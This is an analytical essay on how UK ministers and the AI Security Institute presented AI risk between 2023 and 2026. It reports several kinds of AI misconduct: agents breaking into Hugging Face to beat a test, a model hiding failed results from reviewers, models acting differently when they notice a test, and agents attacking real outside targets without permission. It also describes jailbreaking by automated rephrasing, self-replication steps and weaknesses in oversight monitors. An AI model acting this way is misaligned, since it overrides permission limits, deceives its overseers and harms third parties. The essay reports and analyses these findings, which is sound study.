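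Some other insiders are at least as worried. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Both were interviewed by Palisade Research, a non-profit, as reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, and many worked in safety teams. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

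People who choose to work on AI safety were probably already more worried than average. They may also have seen unreleased models that university researchers have not, so their estimates deserve attention. But a minister who quotes one of these estimates as "what experts think" leaves out the views of most of the field.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is a joint review of research. It is a good guide to the state of the evidence, but it doesn't poll researchers, so it can't show how many hold each opinion about extinction. The growing concerns in its February 2026 edition are deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological weapons. These are all forms of misuse, and they overlap with the worries that ranked near the top in both large surveys.

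### What experts disagree about

Beliefs about AGI account for some of the difference. In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who doubted AGI were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%). These are correlations, and the large majority of both groups were worried about other things.

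Familiarity with safety research may matter too. A central idea in that research is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same things, such as power or avoiding shutdown, because they would find them useful. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of the term, and the experts who worried least tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry look for the arguments.

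Some experts know the arguments well and still reject them. In Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher separates three claims that often appear together:

- Power would help an AI system to achieve many different goals.
- Many AI systems would therefore try to gain power.
- They would try to gain so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

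Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk depends on the third claim, and that its leading defences don't establish it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might have similar competing values. He asked a chatbot whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

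The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a long task. According to the investigation that SMARTmania describes, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test was scoring them and to beat it. They took unauthorised access because it was useful, which is a small example of Thorstad's second claim but very far from an example of the third.

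Other researchers want to approach AI safety through ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found eight kinds of risk, including deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and failures on noisy or unusual data. Most of the work they reviewed resembled safety research in fields such as aviation and medicine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accept that extreme risks are important but object to making them the field's main purpose. They argue that this focus could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what safety work involves and make people who doubt those risks resist safety measures in general.

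Their review probably underrepresents work on extreme risks, because they stopped searching on 1 November 2023 and mostly left out papers that had not been peer reviewed and discussion on the specialist forums where much of the debate about loss of control takes place. Their practical point still applies to British policy, where parliamentary committees with very different concerns have recommended similar safeguards.

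### How politicians and researchers describe AI

Political and technical texts often cover different subjects. A government spokesperson told The Independent that AI offered "huge opportunities" for the economy and people's lives, "but public trust is critical". *UK Compass*, a study of how people in Britain talk about AI, found that politicians and other elites describe it in terms of journeys, races and war. These images fit ministers' usual themes of growth and national security. The public is more likely to talk about brains, machines, monsters and fakes.

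Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight categories describe ways a system can go wrong, and hardly any of them would make sense in a speech about growth. In an invented example, a transport minister says that driverless cars must earn the public's trust, while an engineer reports that their cameras miss one snow-covered road sign in 50. Both could be right, because the minister is talking about people's attitudes and the engineer about a fault. The minister has not given an estimate of danger to compare with the engineer's.

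Researchers also tend to state their uncertainty more openly. AI Impacts asked for percentages and dates, so readers can see that respondents disagreed. But a figure such as 10% can look precise and still hide as much doubt as a vague word such as "unlikely".

### What the surveys cannot show

None of these surveys asked British policymakers and technical experts the same questions about AI risk. Teneo's came closest, but it asked MPs what would persuade other MPs, and asked technology workers to guess the answer. Polls of politicians on AI have also been rare elsewhere. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions, a survey of 690 local officials. It also cites a study that compared American voters with AI experts. Both groups wanted regulation, but voters thought large-scale risks were more likely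 and would do more damage.

The British polls give little reason to think that MPs care less about safety than researchers do. In 2023, only one MP in seven would have put growth first, and 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. Criminal misuse was prominent in both the Teneo poll and the UCL survey. A stronger claim would require comparing answers to different questions, sometimes asked years apart.

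The views of MPs are also a poor guide to those of ministers, who receive classified briefings and have to defend government policy. Likewise, the views of conference authors from around the world are a poor guide to those of the people who test models at AISI. In 2024, a Lords committee called existential risk a remote possibility, but this was the collective view of a few peers after months of taking evidence, rather than a poll result.

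A useful study would ask ministers, MPs, officials and government scientists, all in the same month, how likely they thought a specific harm was by a specific date, how confident they were and what they wanted done about it. It would need to report the full range of answers as well as the median, because researchers' answers to the AI Impacts survey varied so widely that a politician could disagree sharply with the typical researcher and still agree with hundreds of others.

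## How did ministers present the government's own test results in 2025 and early 2026?

Peter Kyle, Keir Starmer's first technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" on AI. Later in the speech, he said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided "at all costs". He also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government published the speech as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

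By this time AISI had been testing models for more than a year, so Kyle could cite the government's own results, whereas ministers in 2023 mostly had reviews of other people's research to quote. He said that in 2024 AI models had for the first time matched people with PhDs on sets of chemistry and biology questions, that AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every model it tested, and that those safeguards were "not currently sufficient".

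Kyle's warning about control was stronger than anything in the October 2023 papers, though he gave no probability or date and admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risk. Taken literally, "at all costs" would justify halting work on the most advanced systems, but he proposed research and testing, and promised that the tests would not hinder the sale of AI products or slow innovation.

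### What the new name changed

Kyle said that AISI's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and were not deciding what counted as bias or discrimination, although ministers had included social harms when they described the institute's purpose in 2023. He kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. He also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

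Loss of control was less prominent in the written announcements. In its press release, DSIT explained the new name with examples of misuse: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) used the same examples to explain the name in a letter to Chi Onwurah ten days later. AISI continued to work on loss of control, although a reader of either list could have thought it was giving up the subject. According to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*, it published its approach to misuse and loss of control in March and a set of self-replication tests in the spring.

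Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". AISI's publications mostly support him, despite the list of subjects it would no longer cover. Its posts from before the renaming are mainly about weapons, hacking, AI agents and safeguards, and none has a title about bias or free speech. After the renaming, its researchers continued to study political persuasion and whether chatbots misinform voters, which are close to the subjects Kyle seemed to rule out. Judging by these posts, the renaming removed a part of the remit that AISI had hardly used. The renaming also made clear to people who wanted government tests of bias that AISI would not run them.

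Supporters saw continuity in AISI's work. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to keep working with it. Neither man was a disinterested judge, since DSIT chose both quotations for its own press release, which also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more wary in the institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate security weaknesses in the models, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear AI for military use before it was ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. AISI could not easily meet that condition because it depends on companies for access to their models.

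### How AISI tests a model

A company gives AISI access to a version of its model, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. Staff start with questions and short puzzles that a computer can mark. In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. Longer tasks include writing instructions for a laboratory experiment.

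To test a model as an agent, staff connect it to a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. They may then test it on a *cyber range*, a network of computers built to resemble a real target. They usually run each task ten times, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In other studies, AISI gives people a task and compares those who have AI help with those who don't.

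A separate team attacks the safeguards. The New York Times watched four members of the team ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the question until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The team reports such results to the company behind the chatbot, which tries to fix the problem.

### What the Frontier AI Trends Report measured

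The AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies until late 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full report, published on 18 December 2025, covers more than 30 models.

| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for an apprentice with under a year's experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
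| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | 42% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts' score |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Time for an expert to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes for one model | Over 7 hours for a model released six months later |

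Solving the cyber puzzles shows that a model has particular skills, but not that it can combine them in an attack. On one cyber range, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. The software tasks are also well defined, yet the best models failed more than half of the hour-long ones. A company can't rely on a tool that fails half the time, but a criminal may not mind if failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them.

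Experts with PhDs scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a result 60% better is still only about 61%. A score on written questions is also weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an experiment. AISI came closer to measuring that by asking non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54% of the AI group would have.

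AISI tested some AI-written instructions in a laboratory and found them feasible. It also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory work, and that those who used it more did better. Greater use may not have caused the better results, because the most determined novices may also have consulted the model most. AISI concluded that some barriers limiting risky research to specialists were eroding. To estimate the chance of an attack, it would also have needed evidence about who wants to make a weapon, whether they could get the materials and whether the police would catch them.

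The self-replication tests cover four steps: obtaining a copy of the model, getting computing power, installing the copy and keeping it running. The best scores were 84% for getting computing power and 46% for installing the copy. A real system would have to complete all four steps in order without anyone noticing, and AISI thought current models were unlikely to manage it.

The safeguard result comes from two models and one kind of request. AISI was looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and it found one for every system it tested. Protection varied greatly, even within one model, where a jailbreak for biological requests took five hours of expert work and one for other harmful requests took ten minutes. Models that anyone can download were also much easier to break. The time taken measures only how long the safeguard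 holds, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

AISI warned that the report was not a forecast and that test results might not carry over to real use. It also thought it might have underestimated the models, because it did not always give them the best tools or as much computing power as they could use.

### Which findings did the government put first?

DSIT published a press release the same day, with an accompanying UK government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The table compares the report with the press release.

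| Subject | AISI's report | DSIT's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, software and biology | First in the summary, with figures | After safeguards, with figures |
| Safeguards | Improving but very uneven, with flaws in every system | First finding, "huge strides", with flaws in every system |
| Self-replication | Success up from 5% to 60% | "Early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy", without figures |
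| Deliberate underperformance in tests | Possible on instruction, not yet seen without it | Not mentioned |
| Worst case | "Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", uncertain | Not mentioned |
| Persuasion and emotional dependence | A chapter on effects on society | Not mentioned |
| Freely available models | Four to eight months behind the best private ones | Not mentioned |

DSIT's press release was mostly accurate. It included the most alarming capability figures, reported the rapid progress in hacking and biology, and said that protection varied between companies. But the order of its findings made it more reassuring than AISI's summary. The first finding was that safeguards, which Kyle had called insufficient ten months earlier, were improving.

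DSIT described the increase from minutes to hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. AISI had calculated the same figure, but for two particular models, and had warned in the same chapter that progress was much more limited for some systems and kinds of misuse. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so newer models are not necessarily safer. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers can automate much of the work, hours of expert labour become a less useful measure of protection.

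The sentence on autonomy was the least faithful to the report. DSIT wrote that no models in AISI's tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI had said only that it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves, or deliberately doing badly in tests (*sandbagging*), without being told to. It had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging with an automated monitor and found none, but acknowledged that the monitor might have missed some. In a few cases, models had noticed they were in a test and acted differently. AISI's attackers had also extracted harmful answers from every system, so DSIT's sentence can be true only of unprovoked behaviour.

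DSIT slightly understated one result. It said the expert-level cyber task that a model completed in 2025 required "up to 10 years" of experience, but AISI had written that such tasks typically require more than ten.

In the press release, Narayan spoke about protections, cooperation with developers and growth, but cited no particular result. Jade Leung mentioned both AI's "extraordinary potential" and the need for independent evaluation. She worked for both AISI and the prime minister, so the press release did not present only politicians' views.

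At least one news story, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, took its headline from the finding DSIT had put first. It attributed the "huge strides" to AISI and repeated the slip about ten years and the claim that models had shown no harmful or spontaneous behaviour. It did not mention the self-replication scores.

### Did the report replace speculation with evidence?

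Narayan said the report put "evidence, not speculation, at the heart of how we think about AI". In the factsheet, the UK government said it was meant to "cut through hype and misinformation".

The claim is fair for what models can do in tests. In 2023 officials could say little more than that an AI system able to copy itself would be worrying. Two years later AISI could break that ability into steps and show which were difficult for models. Scores had risen on almost every ability AISI tracked, so the results did not make the concern look like hype.

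The claim is much weaker for the likelihood of harm. AISI did not estimate the probability of a biological attack or loss of control. It wrote that many experts took a catastrophic loss of control seriously, citing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from May 2023. For the most extreme risk, the government's main collection of test evidence therefore still relied on the same signed statement that Sunak had quoted. AISI added that catastrophic loss of control was uncertain but severe enough to deserve close attention. This argument is reasonable, but the test scores do not show how many experts are worried or whether they are right.

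DSIT conceded much of this near the end of its press release, where it said the report was not an assessment of "real-world AI risks today". Outsiders also had few ways to check the results, because AISI did not name the models and withheld the details of its most dangerous tests. AISI had good reasons for secrecy about biological weapons, but readers had to take more on trust than with an ordinary scientific paper.

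Some of AISI's language did reach Parliament. In February 2026 an MP or peer asked how DSIT defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026) replied in March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that many experts took the possibility seriously, in words very close to those of AISI's report. But the report had described a "catastrophic, irreversible" loss of control, and the matching sentence in his answer left out both adjectives.

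### Mythos and the letter to businesses

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared people would use it to attack computer networks. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could do before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, which included industrial control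 systems.

The AI Security Institute had told Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated company had no security staff, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Two days later, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis warned company leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but "that is now shifting". They cited AISI's tests of Mythos, as Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* noted. In the Financial Times, the head of the NCSC urged organisations to raise their basic standards of security, techUK reported.

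This letter matched the technical evidence more closely than any other political statement from this period. Like the ministers, AISI had written that more models with such abilities were likely to follow, and had recommended ordinary precautions such as security updates and access controls.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics who thought the danger was exaggerated pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. A model's ability in a test doesn't show that it will cause harm. But a few weeks without visible harm after a release are weak evidence of safety, since criminals may need time to learn how to use a new tool and victims may not discover an attack immediately.

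Ministers also used AISI's access to Mythos as evidence of British influence. In the Commons on 20 May, a minister mentioned the testing before discussing a bill on cyber security (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). In the Lords on 16 June, another minister said that AISI had been one of only "a handful of organisations" to test both Mythos and Fable, a later Anthropic model, before release. The minister next cited £1.6 billion of investment in British AI, but did not describe AISI's findings in that answer (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

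### The doubling time shortens

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had privately revised that to every 4.7 months. At the new rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, rather than nearly three times. AISI published the new estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Narayan gave Parliament a similar figure in September.

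Some of the difference may come from the periods measured. The chart in the Trends Report included models from early 2023 onwards, while the February estimate began in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason through problems step by step. AISI described the change as an acceleration. It also found that the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, an American non-profit, implied 4.2 months for software tasks.

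Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend, because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, and in three of ten attempts it solved the range that the earlier version had failed to solve.

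These measurements have errors in both directions. AISI's limit on text made the models look weaker than they were. But according to a summary of its work, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that cheats may get credit for skills it lacks. AISI also said its trend line was neither a law nor a prediction. "Doubling every five months" describes tasks in a test, but a listener could easily mistake it for the growth rate of cyberattacks or the damage they cause.

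### Can people keep watch over AI systems?

On 21 May AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. Oversight here means people's ability to check AI systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate what went wrong. The report draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits.

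The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing oversight methods mostly work well on today's systems but depend on features that developers may not keep. For example, many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for signs of a harmful plan. A developer could build a model that reasons entirely in internal numbers, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence. The researchers found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They concluded that its foundations were "likely to erode" and that newer methods were not ready to replace them.

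The experts disagreed about some of the most important questions, including whether models with hidden reasoning would take over and whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring only a system's actions. The report did not date the loss of oversight or estimate the probability of any resulting disaster. It consisted largely of expert judgements about the future, the kind of evidence that ministers had contrasted with hard numbers in December.

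Models were getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour, so good behaviour in a test was becoming weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. In April AISI had put an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it. In December the government had based its reassurance on the absence of bad behaviour in tests of this sort.

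By late September 2026, AISI had also disclosed an incident of its own, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cyber test. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack outside targets through their software suppliers. A month later, AISI wrote to the prime minister about the risks of advanced AI.

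## What changed when the AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in November 2026?

At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September 2026, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security. AISI's directors later wrote to warn him that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, and a cyberattack disrupted the government's benefits services. Less than three months after his September answer, Burnham told MPs that the world was "at the tipping point". He passed on the institute's doubts along with its warning, but Downing Street left the doubts out of its press release.

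### From September to November

AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, pressed him to do much more, writing to him and the heads of the UN and the OECD to propose a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported Jones's remark that opinions ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" before companies sold their shares. He thought governments had to step in "either way". That is a fair case for starting talks, which require little, but a weaker one for any particular treaty, because rules to prevent extinction would look very different from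 rules against exaggerated share offers. A Cabinet Office spokesperson described the AI Security Institute as the best-funded institute of its kind in the world.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a speech on "the age of superintelligence". In 2023 Rishi Sunak had mentioned superintelligence only among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". The measures Narayan promised in October were more ordinary, covering incident reporting and the security of essential services.

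### What AISI's directors wrote

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. They were mainly concerned with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The longest published extracts are in Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, a report for a small technology news site, and Reuters quoted other passages. Together they show an argument with four steps:

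- AI companies already use AI to develop their next models, and do so more and more.
- Nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems.
- AI development could therefore pass increasingly to AI systems and speed up, while people's ability to monitor those systems weakens.
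- On the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, "with potentially significant consequences for harm".

The directors introduced the last step with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain".

The second step is easy to misread because "ensuring" is a very demanding standard. Hospitals have no method for ensuring that surgeons never make mistakes either. The risk depends on how often a model goes wrong, how badly, and whether anyone notices in time. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is a good reason for caution, though it is not evidence that they will fail. An engineer who wanted to open a bridge would similarly have to show that it could carry the traffic.

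AISI's directors took a stronger position than GO-Science had in the best-known official sentence of 2023, but they described a milder outcome. GO-Science had written that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat, and had left the estimates to other experts. AISI's directors stated their own belief about losing the ability to control AI. They described the result as significant harm, whereas GO-Science had discussed human extinction.

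The directors' sentence contains three hedges ("believe", "highly uncertain" and "could"), so nobody could turn it into a probability. A scientist who put the chance at 20% and one who put it at 80% might both have signed it.

### The letter, the hearing and the press release

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. The four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) is dated the next day, and Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on Monday. 10 Downing Street published its press release at 3.14pm that day, and the letter followed ten minutes later. Some reporters had already published their stories. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) first appeared at 2.58pm, before anyone could compare the prime minister's account with the letter.

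| | AISI's letter | Burnham to MPs | Downing Street's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | AI "could" outpace control | Read out AISI's sentence, and said AI "could tip" into significant harm | Rapid progress "brings huge risks" |
| Timing | "On the current course" | "We're at the tipping point" | "Approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
| Stated confidence | "Highly uncertain" | "Highly uncertain", quoting AISI | "It looks like we could be approaching" the point |

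Burnham included the qualification "highly uncertain" when he read AISI's conclusion to the committee, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. He added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, much as Sunak had said in 2023.

The phrase does not appear in the release from 10 Downing Street. Officials included softer hedges, such as "it looks like", but attached them to the prime minister's impressions. Readers of the release would not have known that the government's own scientists had serious doubts about their conclusion. Since Burnham had just read the qualification aloud, this difference in stated confidence looks more like a drafting choice than a disagreement with AISI.

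Several news outlets lost or changed the qualification too:

- ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gave AISI's conclusion without it.
- The Bangladeshi site bdnews24, in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), also dropped it, and presented AISI's conclusion as Burnham's own.
- IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* kept the phrase but applied it to the pace of progress.
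- The Associated Press report on WSOC-TV said that AISI "is not certain". That suggests much less doubt, because a person who is 95% sure of something is not certain of it.

"Tipping point" seems to have been Burnham's phrase. Reuters and the Associated Press both attribute it to him, and in the release he bases it on his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. His confidence varied on the same day. In the release he first said that the world "could be approaching" a tipping point, then that it "is approaching" one, and he told the committee that it had arrived. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, used the second version in a headline for Politics.co.uk.

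The meaning of "tipping point" also changed. Downing Street defined it as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. Burnham described it to the committee as the point where AI could become a technology that does significant harm. The two points could be years apart, or the second could come without the first. The term also suggests a sudden change that is hard to reverse, but people could lose the ability to oversee AI gradually, as AISI's researchers had described in May.

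Burnham proposed four "guardrails" and wanted the G20 countries to agree them in 2027. The first, as 10 Downing Street described it, was that AI should follow people's wishes, and that people should be able to notice and intervene when it doesn't. But AISI's directors had just told him that nobody knew how to ensure that a model does what its developers want. The guardrail could therefore be a goal for researchers, or a reason to hold back more powerful models until somebody finds a method. Downing Street did not choose between the two. In the meantime, it asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, which is close to the voluntary arrangement that already existed.

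### Is AI already building AI?

De Zoete and Burnikell supported their first step with figures from two companies. OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Faisal pointed out that nobody had independently audited either figure.

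OpenAI's figure measures how much the agents were used and is weak evidence of what they achieved. A company could double it by running agents on experiments it later discards. Anthropic's figure is more informative because it measures who leads the work. However, Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work that AI led, so it was not yet recursive self-improvement as AISI and Downing Street used the term.

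Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its research speed due to AI. This is consistent with AI doing 26% of the work. If AI finished that share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

A faster laboratory would produce runaway progress only through a feedback loop, in which better models speed up research and that research produces still better models sooner. The loop can stall if improvements become harder to find. For example, if AI made researchers 35% faster but the next model took 35% more work than the last, a company would release models on the same schedule as before, even though AI was doing much more of the work.

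The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the best evidence for AISI's statement that self-improvement is getting closer. The evidence supports that statement fairly well, but it does not show that a feedback loop has begun. Two measurements are also a poor basis for a forecast, and the work people still do may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

Anthropic's conduct suggests it takes the possibility seriously. In November Amodei proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, among other rules. The Associated Press reported that, on the day of Burnham's hearing, he announced that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. A delay costs money, so it is somewhat better evidence of concern than an essay, although a reputation for caution can also be good for business.

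### Can people still check what AI systems do?

The letter's claim about monitoring has more direct support. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in mid-November, and found it hiding failed results from reviewers. AISI also had the model look for known safety violations in transcripts, records of what an AI system has done. According to Faisal, the model missed violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when AISI showed it the chain of thought, a model's written-out reasoning.

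These figures matter because people could not read everything that thousands of AI systems doing research would produce, so companies would have to use other AI systems to check it. The second figure is surprising because AISI's May report on oversight had treated written reasoning as one of the best sources of evidence about what a model is doing, but here it seems to have made the reviewer perform worse. The reasoning may have contained excuses that the reviewer accepted, though this is only a guess.

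In 85% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected it was being tested, so the tests may have made its behaviour look better than it is. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

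OpenAI's finding is useful evidence that test results don't always make a model look better than it is. But it concerns one kind of behaviour, and the company was studying its own products. OpenAI also largely agrees with AISI about the limits of testing. It accepted in the same post that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, and that more capable models are better at recognising artificial tests.

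University researchers have made similar complaints about the available methods. In September, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI in *Flying blind into the AI age*. But Dhar and Sedoc (2026), of New York University, write in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology are "practically impossible" and that governments and companies should control how people use it.

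Dhar and Sedoc base this partly on several years of building DBOT, a set of AI agents that estimates what a company's shares are worth. Each agent has a simple task, such as comparing the company with its competitors. Their approach suits a system like DBOT, which has a known purpose and known users, better than it suits AISI's main worry, a model that helps build its successor inside a laboratory, because that may happen before any customer has used the model.

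### The test result Burnham had seen

On 1 December, the day after the hearing, AISI published a test result that it had shared with Burnham before he spoke on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Comparing his words only with the work AISI had published by then would therefore underestimate the evidence he had.

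The AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company that does confidential research. To succeed, a model had to obtain an encrypted version of the system administrator's password. In earlier tests AISI had planted a weakness for models to find, but this time it planted none. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had also gone through a security review.

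AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the cybersecurity test, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told The Guardian. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

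AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reported that the network was also smaller and simpler than a real one, with no cloud services, ordinary users or security staff. The test could not show whether the model would have escaped notice. However, the NCSC thought the network was probably better protected than many real companies' networks, and AISI believed its results understated what the models could do.

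Downing Street had claimed that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Zero Energy supports a narrower version, that AI's hacking skills were advancing faster than AISI expected. "Anyone" is too broad, because the heads of the leading AI companies had been predicting faster progress than most experts. The test also measured hacking, not AI research, so it is only indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement. It is a reason to take the directors' uncertainty literally, because their institute had just made a confident but wrong forecast about AI. AISI had expected too little progress this time, but its next error could be in the other direction.

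### What was known about the attack on the benefits system?

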